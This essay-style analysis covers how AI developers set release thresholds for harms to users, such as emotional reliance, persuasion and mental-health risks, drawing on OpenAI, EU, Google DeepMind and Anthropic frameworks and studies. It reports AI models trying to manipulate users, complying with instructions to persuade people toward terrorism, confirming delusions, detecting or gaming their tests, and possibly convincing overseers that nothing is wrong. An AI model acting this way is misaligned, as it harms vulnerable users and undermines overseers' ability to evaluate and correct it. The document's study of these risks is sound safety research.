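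The criteria also leave OpenAI a good deal of discretion. The company tracks AI self-improvement partly because faster progress could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". That concern is reasonable, but its causal pathway is not obviously clearer than one from mass manipulation to political violence.

Still, OpenAI's list is sensible for its purpose. If a harm is sudden or permanent, waiting for victims is unacceptable, so the developer has to act on what the model can do. A slow, reversible harm leaves time to observe users and respond, which is a good reason to apply the threshold after launch rather than have none. The developer would commit to restricting or withdrawing the product if monitoring produced a specified result.

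### The removal of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework included persuasion as a tracked category, but the April 2025 revision dropped it. OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria, given the framework's definition of severe harm, and that many of them needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also supported state legislation on labelling the origin of AI content, and promised to keep studying the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effect on emotional well-being. This research might well uncover a problem, but the framework would not require OpenAI to hold back a model because of it.

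Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions from specialists in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, called the decision "a mistake given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, argued that it ignored context, because persuasion might be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies demoting risks just as their systems came close to posing them.

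An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked Goldman and Kahn not to name him, defended the change. He thought persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than help with a chemical attack or a cyberattack. He has a point, particularly because a persuasive model may also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that conversations with a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories. That is a reason to specify the setting and purpose of the persuasion in the threshold. Biological knowledge also has good uses, such as in medicine, and OpenAI accounts for this by asking whether a novice could use the model to create a known threat.

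The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that there is a case for leaving a harm out of the thresholds if people can deal with it after it starts. But Mowshowitz objected that a sufficiently persuasive system could convince the people who would have to correct the harm that nothing was wrong. It might even convince them that it was not especially persuasive. Mowshowitz thought this problem would begin well below the level that OpenAI's original framework called Critical.

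This shows that reversibility depends on how persuasive the model is, though not that current chatbots can disable their own oversight in this way. OpenAI should therefore have judged reversibility at the level of ability that a threshold would name, since a framework for preparing in advance is supposed to cover future models. Emotional reliance raises a milder version of the same problem, since attached users may oppose a change that would help them.

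OpenAI could have taken the less drastic step of making persuasion a Research Category, a status the 2025 framework created for capabilities that fail the criteria but still deserve work. Nuclear and radiological risk has this status, even though OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Researchers can study persuasion with ordinary volunteers, but OpenAI did not include it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, but the changes it described concerned monitoring, alignment and security, with no mention of persuasion.

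### The EU's two lists

The EU took a different approach in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its July 2025 chapter on safety and security requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that this search covers public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being, with examples ranging from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. For each risk they identify, signatories must write scenarios of how it could arise.

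The open part of the list does not make every release fail, because finding a possible risk only starts an assessment. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, then decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process until every identified risk is acceptable. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets a demanding written standard of evidence, under which signatories will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk.

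METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might put this into practice. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, wrote it for an imaginary company, drawing mainly on the Code. The company reviews a wide range of possible harms, including threats to freedom of expression, economic security and animal welfare. It always selects the four fixed risks, and adds others based on whether they stem from the model's advanced capabilities, how far they could affect society, how fast they would develop and how easily people could remedy them. For each selected risk, the company defines capability tiers, including at least one that its models have not reached, and the safeguards each tier requires. It publishes its reasons for including or excluding each risk it considered.

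METR's imaginary company considers how fast a harm develops and how easily it can be remedied when deciding whether to add a risk to its list, whereas OpenAI's framework can exclude a risk on those grounds alone. The imaginary company could therefore add a slow harm if it was widespread enough.

Lawmakers had already fought over how much of the Code's list should be compulsory. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), representatives of the institutions that negotiated the AI Act protested that a draft had made the assessment of various risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary", which they said "was never the intention" of the deal. They feared that a shorter list would omit harms the law was meant to cover, which is the opposite of the worry about unlimited scope. Their protest also suggests that where the list ends is a political question, which legislators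 can settle more legitimately than a company can.

Even a harm on the compulsory list may not have a usable threshold. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote partly to meet the Code, includes harmful manipulation in its risk tiers but defines no levels for it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks. It argues that monitoring after deployment may suit manipulation better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for influence operations, which need an audience. But monitoring can support a threshold only if OpenAI specifies a result that would make it act, and it doesn't do so in the framework.

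The same document sets a much lower bar for severity than OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. Its definition of systemic risk includes material contributions to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". The 2,000 deaths in the invented example would not meet this criterion, because each would be a separate incident. A threshold for emotional reliance would need to count harm across users over a stated period, such as a year.

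### A lower tier for significant harm

Most of these rules reserve firm action for catastrophes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers somewhat less serious harm. Its main thresholds, Critical Capability Levels, mark abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. Version 3.1, published in April, introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These are capability thresholds in their own right, separate from the framework's alert thresholds, which give early warning that a model may be approaching a critical level.

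When a model reaches a tracked level, Google DeepMind assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and releases the model externally only if it judges that risk acceptable. At a critical level, it also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the deployment is safe enough. Including the milder harm is easier to justify because the response is proportionate. Severity can determine how strongly a developer responds to a harm as well as whether the developer includes it.

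Google DeepMind has so far set only two tracked levels, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and one for models that might evade human oversight. Harmful manipulation has a critical level but no tracked one. A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in severe additional harm. Google DeepMind labels this threshold exploratory too, but it is written down, and its definition refers to what happens to people during their interactions with the model.

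Google DeepMind also notes that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. It treats both as reasons against very costly security measures but keeps manipulation on its list. This seems a better use of these points than OpenAI's, because a slow harm can still justify a less costly precaution.

The company says it may add more tracked levels, and one for manipulation or emotional reliance would be a natural next step. It would first have to define "significant". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at the research group GovAI, welcomes the new tier but notes that the framework doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. This gap would matter even more for effects on users, because a small change in the definition could bring in millions of mildly affected people. A numerical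 limit would help, such as a maximum number of additional cases of serious reliance per 10,000 users.

Lowering the severity a threshold requires also widens its scope, because far more products cause significant harm than severe harm. A developer that includes milder harms will therefore need milder responses, such as a larger study or a protected setting for vulnerable users. Otherwise the consequences of false alarms would soon become hard to justify.

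### Marginal risk and many small additions

Companies can also narrow the scope by counting only marginal risk, the harm a release would add to what would occur anyway, when they test against the threshold. If lonely people would become equally reliant on a rival chatbot, blocking one company's release may protect nobody.

Which harms count depends on the baseline. OpenAI's "net new" criterion gives the tools of 2021 as an example of a baseline, and Google DeepMind defines its misuse levels relative to a world without generative AI. Both companies thus use an old baseline to decide what counts as dangerous, but they let the current market influence their safeguards. Google DeepMind reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk. Before OpenAI relaxes its requirements in response to a rival's poorly protected release,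 it must confirm that the release has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the rival.

Max Tegmark and Gary Marcus, two prominent critics of AI companies, warned Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI's clause pointed to a race to the bottom. The conditions make a quick race less likely, but harm could still build up slowly if each release adds a little and becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a threshold allows each release to raise the rate of some harm by up to 2% compared with the products already on the market. Ten releases could then raise it by 22%, and fifty by 169%, even though each one met the threshold. Several companies update their models every few months, so fifty releases would not take long.

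A fixed baseline prevents this. If the limit is 2% above the rate on a particular date, a second release that adds another 2% will fail. But this can be unfair to the last company to release, which might have to withhold a model that adds very little to the rate because its competitors' models have already reached the limit. Its users could then turn to those competitors. A cap on the total therefore works best as a shared limit on the whole industry, like a limit on pollution in a city's air. A company can still apply a cap to its own successive models, since it controls all of them.

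Marginal risk is useful for judging what one release would change, but it is dangerous to use as the only test. A developer should report both the change since its last version and the total change since a fixed date.

### Who closes the list

The strongest part of the original objection is that developers choose which harms to examine. OpenAI removed persuasion under criteria it had written itself, and when the EU's Code brought manipulation back, the company left the tiers for it empty. But developers needn't make the selection alone. A legislature or regulator can require a short core list, as the EU has done, and developers can publish their reasons for leaving other harms out, as METR's imaginary company does. Outsiders could then challenge an omission before a release instead of discovering it afterwards.

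OpenAI's five criteria could be a good starting point for a list of effects on users, with three changes. The developer should measure outcomes in people, whether or not a distinct capability causes them. Severity should be based on the total harm across all users over a fixed period. And the developer should ask whether it could detect and reverse a harm before the total became unacceptable, instead of whether the harm is instantaneous or irremediable. If it could, a threshold for restricting or withdrawing the model after release may be enough. Otherwise, the threshold has to apply before release.

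Emotional reliance would probably qualify on these terms if researchers can agree on a definition. Persuasion would qualify in specified settings where a trial can measure changes in belief, such as conversations about how to vote, but someone would still have to decide how large a change is too large. Job loss is still a poor candidate for a rule about individual releases because it depends on employers' decisions about many competing products. Researchers could rarely trace a measured fall in employment to one model that a developer should have held back.

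## Automated scoring of conversations, before and after release

Emotional reliance is a good candidate for such a list partly because developers can already collect evidence about it cheaply by using one language model to grade another. Before release, the grader scores a new model's replies to a set of test conversations. After release, a similar system searches real conversations for signs of trouble. Neither method requires recruiting participants, and the pre-release scores are available in time for the release decision.

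### OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance and mental health

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published later that month, compares the updated model with the 15 August version and introduces two tests. The emotional reliance test checks for replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. The mental health test uses conversations in which the user may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania.

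The model under test replies to each conversation, and a grading model checks whether the reply violates OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's metric, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that pass. It rose from 0.507 for the August version to 0.976 for the October version on emotional reliance, and from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health. On mental health, then, about 73% of the August version's replies failed, compared with about 7% of the October version's.

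OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A failure rate of 73% on the test therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed 73% of users who showed signs of psychosis. This choice of cases also favours the newer version, because the tests probably contain few situations that only the newer version handles badly.

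The scores measure how well the model's replies follow rules that OpenAI wrote, not whether they harm users. A reply that breaks the rules may do no harm to a user who ignores it, and a reply that follows them may still upset someone. For a release threshold, the model's conduct is therefore a proxy measure, and its value depends on how closely it tracks what happens to people.

### Scores without a pass mark

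In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI promised to include both subjects in its standard safety tests for future models. Its system card for GPT-5.1, the next model, confirms that the safety review before deployment included them. But a routine test sets a release threshold only if some result would make the developer hold the model back.

In its October 2025 addendum, OpenAI did not specify how low any score would have had to fall for it to hold back the update. It ran the new tests on the August version retrospectively and published the scores after releasing the October version. The October version scored slightly worse than its predecessor on extremism, at 0.925 against 0.933.

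Little had changed by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the "safe completion rate" as its metric, which also covers actions the model takes. OpenAI runs these tests without its additional safeguards, to make sure the model's "underlying behavior meets our safety bar". It doesn't give a number for that bar where it reports the results, but says that Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, across its safety tests. Astra also did better on a separate set of tests for users under 18, which include emotional reliance.

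Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise compares each model with earlier ones. In its July 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic described the model's results on user wellbeing and related subjects as comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.8. In September, it called the results for Claude Mythos 5.1 "mixed" compared with Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

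The most informative case is from June 2026, when Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, the instructions the model receives before each conversation there, and released the models. A threshold that triggers safeguards would require much the same response, but Anthropic did not commit in advance to a score that would make the fix compulsory. The fix was also narrower than retraining, because instructions on claude.ai do not necessarily protect people who use the model through another company's product.

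The clearest example among Google's models is an older one, Gemini 3 Pro. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would follow an instruction to persuade a user to do something plainly harmful, such as joining a terrorist group. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, while Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 35%.

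Google's own safety report had also found that Gemini 3 Pro was more likely than earlier models to try to manipulate people, but found no evidence that it was better at it. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, though the margins of error were too wide to establish a difference. They think the model probably was more persuasive, but the data are also compatible with no change, so that part of the case is weak. The increase in attempts to manipulate was much clearer, and Google still released the model.

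All three companies thus compare these results with those of earlier models, but none states a score that would have blocked the release. Rules for dangerous capabilities can be vague about numbers too. Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026, after deciding that they had not reached its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but said Anthropic should make clear "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Still, Anthropic has named a biological threshold and accepted consequences for crossing it, while developers have no comparable threshold for replies to people in distress.

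Developers have some good reasons not to set a fixed pass mark. A score of 0.9 on a deliberately difficult test has no meaning on its own, and a developer can raise or lower it by changing the mix of cases. OpenAI also revises its tests, graders and policies, and warns against comparing scores across system cards.

A relative rule would avoid most of this. The developer would run the old and new models on the same conversations with the same grader, and hold back the new model if it scored more than a set amount below the old one. OpenAI's October tests each used more than 1,000 conversations. With 1,000, chance would move a score of 0.926 by less than two percentage points, so a fall of five points would be unlikely to be due to chance. The developer would also need a fixed minimum score, because small declines allowed by the relative rule could add up over several releases.

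### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's weekly users

Once a model is in use, the developer can examine real conversations instead of invented or selected ones. OpenAI did this in October 2025 and published three estimates. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, which allows a rough conversion into numbers of people:

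| Possible sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. OpenAI described the figures as initial estimates of rare events that are hard to detect, and said they might change materially as its methods and users changed. Because the events are so rare, small differences in how OpenAI measures them can greatly change the result.

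The estimates are valuable because they show how many people a developer's decisions about these conversations might affect. Even if the true number were a third of the estimate, hundreds of thousands of people a week would be discussing suicidal plans with ChatGPT. But the figures do not show that ChatGPT made any of them ill, suicidal or lonely. Many people have these problems without using a chatbot, and OpenAI published no comparison with similar people who don't use one.

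It isn't clear whether a rise or a fall in the share of conversations with signs of suicidal intent would be bad. If ChatGPT became better at responding to suicidal users, more of them might confide in it, and the share would rise. A colder model might drive the same people away and lower the share. Withdrawing a model whenever the share rose could therefore remove one that responds better to these users.

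OpenAI also estimated how often ChatGPT responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind. This is more useful for a release decision because the developer controls how its model replies, even when it can't control who writes to it or why. Compared with the August version, OpenAI found 65% fewer replies in recent traffic that fell short of its standards on mental health, and about 80% fewer on emotional reliance.

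### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest public study of this sort, aims to measure something closer to harm. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 and mostly concerns what it calls situational disempowerment. A conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it leaves them with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that go against their values.

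The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of disempowerment potential. A conversation has severe potential to distort a user's view of reality if, for example, Claude confirms the user's delusion about a government plot. For actions, a severe rating means the user hands over many decisions across different parts of life.

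Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 daily. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each type appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

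The researchers also looked for actual distortion, and found evidence of it in users' beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and in their actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then come back to say that they regretted it and that the words weren't theirs. Others had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Most people in this group still held the belief and expressed no regret.

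This is better evidence of harm than a count of distressed users, because it links something Claude wrote to something a person then believed or did. But the researchers had only the text of each conversation, viewed in isolation, and couldn't check what happened afterwards. They think their figures are probably a lower bound, since many people who regret following Claude's advice will never return to tell it. That seems plausible, but false flags inflate the figures, and at rates as low as 0.048%, wrongly flagging even a very small share of conversations would matter.

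Sharma and colleagues compared the grader's ratings with human ratings and found that more than 95% were within one level of the human one. This is a weak test, because on a four-level scale a grader that answered "mild" every time would be within one level for every conversation except the severe ones. An estimate of severe cases depends on the line between moderate and severe, and a grader could put many conversations on the wrong side of it and still do well on this measure. The researchers also found some outright mistakes. Their search for users who treated Claude as a master turned up conversations in which the user was the master and Claude the servant. They caution against treating the results as precise rates.

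A second part of the study shows how difficult it is to blame a particular model. The researchers applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A critic might have cited that rise in calling for Anthropic to withdraw both models.

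The evidence wouldn't have justified that. Conversations about risky subjects became more common over the year, although rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. As the models made fewer simple errors, people may also have submitted fewer ratings about them, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of the sample. The increase continued over several months, whereas a new model alone should have caused a more sudden change. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the trend to any one cause, and a regulator could not fairly have done so.

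### How grading errors can hide a rise in harm

Even if the cause were clear, grading errors could hide a real increase or create a false one. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose again that 15 in every 10,000 users are seriously reliant on a chatbot. The grader has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the reliant users) and 99% specificity (it leaves 99% of the others unflagged).

Out of a million users, 1,500 are reliant, and the grader flags 1,350 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 users, so only about 12% of its flags are correct. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own system, comparing it to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even when it is highly accurate.

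Now suppose that a new version of the chatbot makes 20% more people reliant. Alternatively, suppose that it harms nobody, but the grader's specificity slips from 99% to 98.97%:

| Per million users | Correct flags | False flags | All flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 | 11.9% |
| 20% more reliant users | 1,620 | 9,982 | 11,602 | 14.0% |
| Specificity of 98.97% | 1,350 | 10,285 | 11,635 | 11.6% |

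The real increase raises the number of flags by about 2.4% and the slip in grading raises it by 2.6%, so the two are almost impossible to tell apart from the total alone. Such a slip could easily happen if a new model uses warmer language that the grader misclassifies as encouraging attachment, or if the product attracts users who write in a language that the grader grades less accurately.

If the developer knows the grader's error rates, it can work back from the flags to the true rate:

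true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the old version, the formula correctly gives 15 in 10,000. But if specificity has fallen to 98.97% and the developer still assumes 99%, it gives 18.4 in 10,000, an apparent rise of more than a fifth even though users' reliance has not changed. To know the specificity to within 0.03 percentage points, people would have to check the grader's verdicts on roughly 420,000 users who are not reliant.

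Checking a random sample of the flags takes much less work. If more people have become reliant, the share of correct flags rises from 11.9% to 14.0%, but if the grader has become less accurate, it falls to 11.6%. Reviewers would need to check about 4,200 flagged users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, which is feasible for a large company. The comparison works only if the grader flags the same proportion of reliant users in both versions and reviewers can agree on who is reliant.

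A grader with 99.9% specificity would also help a great deal, because about 57% of its flags would be correct and the same 20% increase in reliance would raise the total number of flags by more than 11%. A false-flag rate of 1% would by itself exceed every rate of severe cases or weekly distress that OpenAI and Anthropic published for these categories, so their systems must be more specific than the one in the illustration, or the companies must be correcting for errors.

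Even the most common of these, severe vulnerability, appeared in only about one in 300 of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. Automated monitoring after release is therefore useful for finding large changes and conversations that deserve a closer look, but poorly suited to a rule that withdraws a model over a modest rise in flags.

### How training toward a score spoils it

Scores from before release avoid many of these problems because the old and new models face the same conversations. But like any measure, these scores become less reliable once people start aiming at them, a problem often called Goodhart's law.

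A model that has never trained on a test of emotional reliance can pass only by handling such conversations well in general. If the developer trains the model to score well on the test, it may instead learn whatever the grader rewards. For example, it might raise its score by saying in every reply that it can't replace friends and family, while still keeping a lonely user talking until three in the morning and leaving them no better off.

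OpenAI was at some risk of this in October 2025, because it used its detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations both to teach the model and to track its performance. It also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 replies, and their reviews can be compared with the automated scores. The table shows how much undesirable replies fell according to each method. The figures for automated tests are calculated from the pass rates that OpenAI published.

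| Subject | Automated tests | Estimate from real traffic | Clinicians' review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 95% | about 80% | 42% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |

The three methods roughly agree on suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI had worked on for longer. On the two newer subjects, the automated tests show a far larger improvement than the clinicians saw. Training toward the grader's standards would produce a gap like this, but so would differences in how the methods were applied. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, whereas the other two methods compared it with the August version of GPT-5, and the methods used different sets of conversations. The safest reading is that the model improved, since all three methods found fewer bad replies, but that the automated tests probably overstate by how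 much.

The clinicians were also an imperfect standard, agreeing with each other about whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. So a 97% pass rate on an automated test means that 97% of the replies met one defensible standard, applied consistently, not that any given clinician would approve of 97% of them.

The best protection is to keep the test that decides a release away from the people and systems that train the model. OpenAI did something similar when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra would resist attempts to get around its safety rules. Half of the hostile prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. A developer could ask outside clinicians to write test conversations about reliance and delusions, and give the training team only the final score. The developer would have to replace these conversations regularly, because repeated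 decisions based on the same test would gradually shape the model even if nobody trained on it directly.

Secrecy doesn't help if the model can detect that it is being tested. OpenAI now looks for what it calls metagaming, or reasoning by a model about how it will be graded or monitored, and lists test awareness as one limitation of its alignment results. A model might respond more carefully to an obviously artificial user than to a real one. Comparing test scores with scores from a sample of real conversations after release would help reveal the difference.

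Users' own ratings do not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings fell below average only when users had apparently judged or acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. Developers have used such ratings in training, and OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

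Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model, a system that scores possible replies during training according to what people are likely to prefer. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting from more replies didn't much change how disempowering the selected replies were. Because the prompts were artificial, this is weak evidence of how often disempowering replies occur in ordinary use. But it suggests that training for general helpfulness and harmlessness won't reliably remove the problem, and that it needs separate testing.

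### The case for blocking a release over conduct

Conduct scores can justify holding back a model even without evidence that the conduct has injured anyone. Similarly, a food inspector can close a kitchen for keeping raw chicken in a warm cupboard without first finding a customer who fell ill. This is reasonable because the inspector knows enough about how food poisoning happens, the practice has no benefit worth protecting, and the owner can easily correct it.

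The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that confirms a frightened user's belief that the police are sending signals through the television. Nobody knows what proportion of such replies leads to serious harm. But a developer loses little by blocking such a model unnecessarily, because it can usually retrain the model or add safeguards and release it soon afterwards. Even a modest probability of serious harm is therefore enough to justify a block.

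Conduct tests also do well on several requirements for a threshold. A developer can fix the conversations, the grader and the pass mark beforehand, and gets the results before anyone is exposed to the model. Because both versions answer the same prompts, a difference between them must come from the models or from chance. For some harms, this may be the only ethical test before release. Kowal and colleagues note that nobody could ethically run an experiment to see whether a chatbot can talk volunteers into terrorism. A developer can, however, easily test whether the chatbot agrees to try.

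The results also show that a strict standard is achievable, since two of the three companies had reduced attempts at harmful persuasion almost to zero. Compliance rose from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to nearly 100% for Gemini 3 Pro, a change large enough to detect with any reasonable cut-off. The threshold would have to specify the model's settings, though, because Gemini 3 Pro attempted harmful persuasion about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly and about 25% of the time when set to reason at length. A developer should therefore test every setting it plans to offer and base the decision on the worst result.

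OpenAI has already accepted this principle in a related area. After the Hugging Face incident, it introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which Astra models had to go through before OpenAI made them broadly available to its own staff as coding agents. These evaluations test a model's conduct, specifically whether it stays within the limits people have set for it. OpenAI introduced them without first learning how much damage each kind of violation would cause. It could make its tests of emotional reliance and mental health blocking in the same way.

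A conduct threshold needs a second test to stop developers from passing it too easily. A chatbot that ended every conversation at the first mention of sadness would probably score very well on a test of emotional reliance, but it would cut off many people who only wanted to talk about a bad day. OpenAI measures refusals of harmless requests alongside unsafe replies, and a release rule should limit both. Clinicians could help write harmless as well as dangerous test conversations, so that a model fails if it encourages a delusion or treats ordinary grief as an emergency.

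## Trials with human participants

Researchers need human participants to measure how a difficult conversation with a model affects a person, because conduct tests only show how the model behaves. The most reliable method is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which volunteers talk to the model. Google DeepMind already has a release threshold that relies on such trials.

### The harmful manipulation threshold

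Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the new category as covering models persuasive enough to change users' beliefs. The threshold requires large, systematic changes in both beliefs and behaviour, in high-stakes settings, that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Most current chatbots can change somebody's beliefs, but that alone does not meet the threshold.

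This threshold is probably the closest any leading developer has come to a red line based on interaction-level evidence, but it isn't one, because a model that crosses it can still go on sale with adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind also warns that the threshold is exploratory and may change substantially, since research on severe manipulation is at an early stage.

The company recommends "Security Level 2+" for the weights of such a model (the numbers that make up the trained system), which should protect them from insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends the same level for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and a higher one only for models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. So although the company argues that slow harm doesn't justify very costly security, it doesn't recommend lighter security for manipulation than for other kinds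 of misuse.

The threshold covers only deliberate misuse, such as a fraudster or propagandist using the model to manipulate other people. It does not apply to a chatbot that makes lonely users dependent without anyone intending it. Like Google DeepMind, xAI tests for this kind of misuse. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks among the capabilities it assesses.

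### Nine trials with 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro in public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

Each participant first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the subject, this was how strongly they supported a policy, how they would divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers then assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions:

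- Cards: participants read six short cards that favoured one side, with no AI involved.
- Explicit steering: participants chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. The model had secret instructions to win them over to one side using manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency.
- Non-explicit steering: participants had the same kind of chat, and the model again had a secret goal. It had no instruction to use manipulative tactics, and the researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.

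Afterwards participants gave their view again and made a decision about money. They could donate part of a bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra bonus on their investment strategy, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change in two ways. Participants who already leaned towards the model's side, or had no preference, counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale. Those who leaned the other way counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. The table compares explicit steering with the cards, using percentages calculated from the published counts.

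| Outcome | Subject | After cards | After explicit steering | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Public policy | 47% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| | Finance | 17% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| | Health | 58% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Belief flipped | Public policy | 31% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| | Finance | 35% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| | Health | 46% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
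| Money committed | Public policy | 12% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| | Finance | 52% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| | Health | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The odds of an outcome are the number of people who experienced it divided by the number who didn't, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. As with a risk ratio, 1 means no difference. An odds ratio can sound more dramatic than the change in the share of people who experienced the outcome. For finance, the odds ratio was 4.76, while the share nearly tripled, from 17% to 49%.

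Participants' beliefs changed more than their willingness to commit money. Explicit steering raised the share who committed money by ten percentage points in finance, but by only one to three points in the other two subjects, where the intervals include no effect. This difference matters for a threshold that covers behaviour as well as beliefs, because a person who tells a researcher that they now favour the risky fund has not yet lost any savings.

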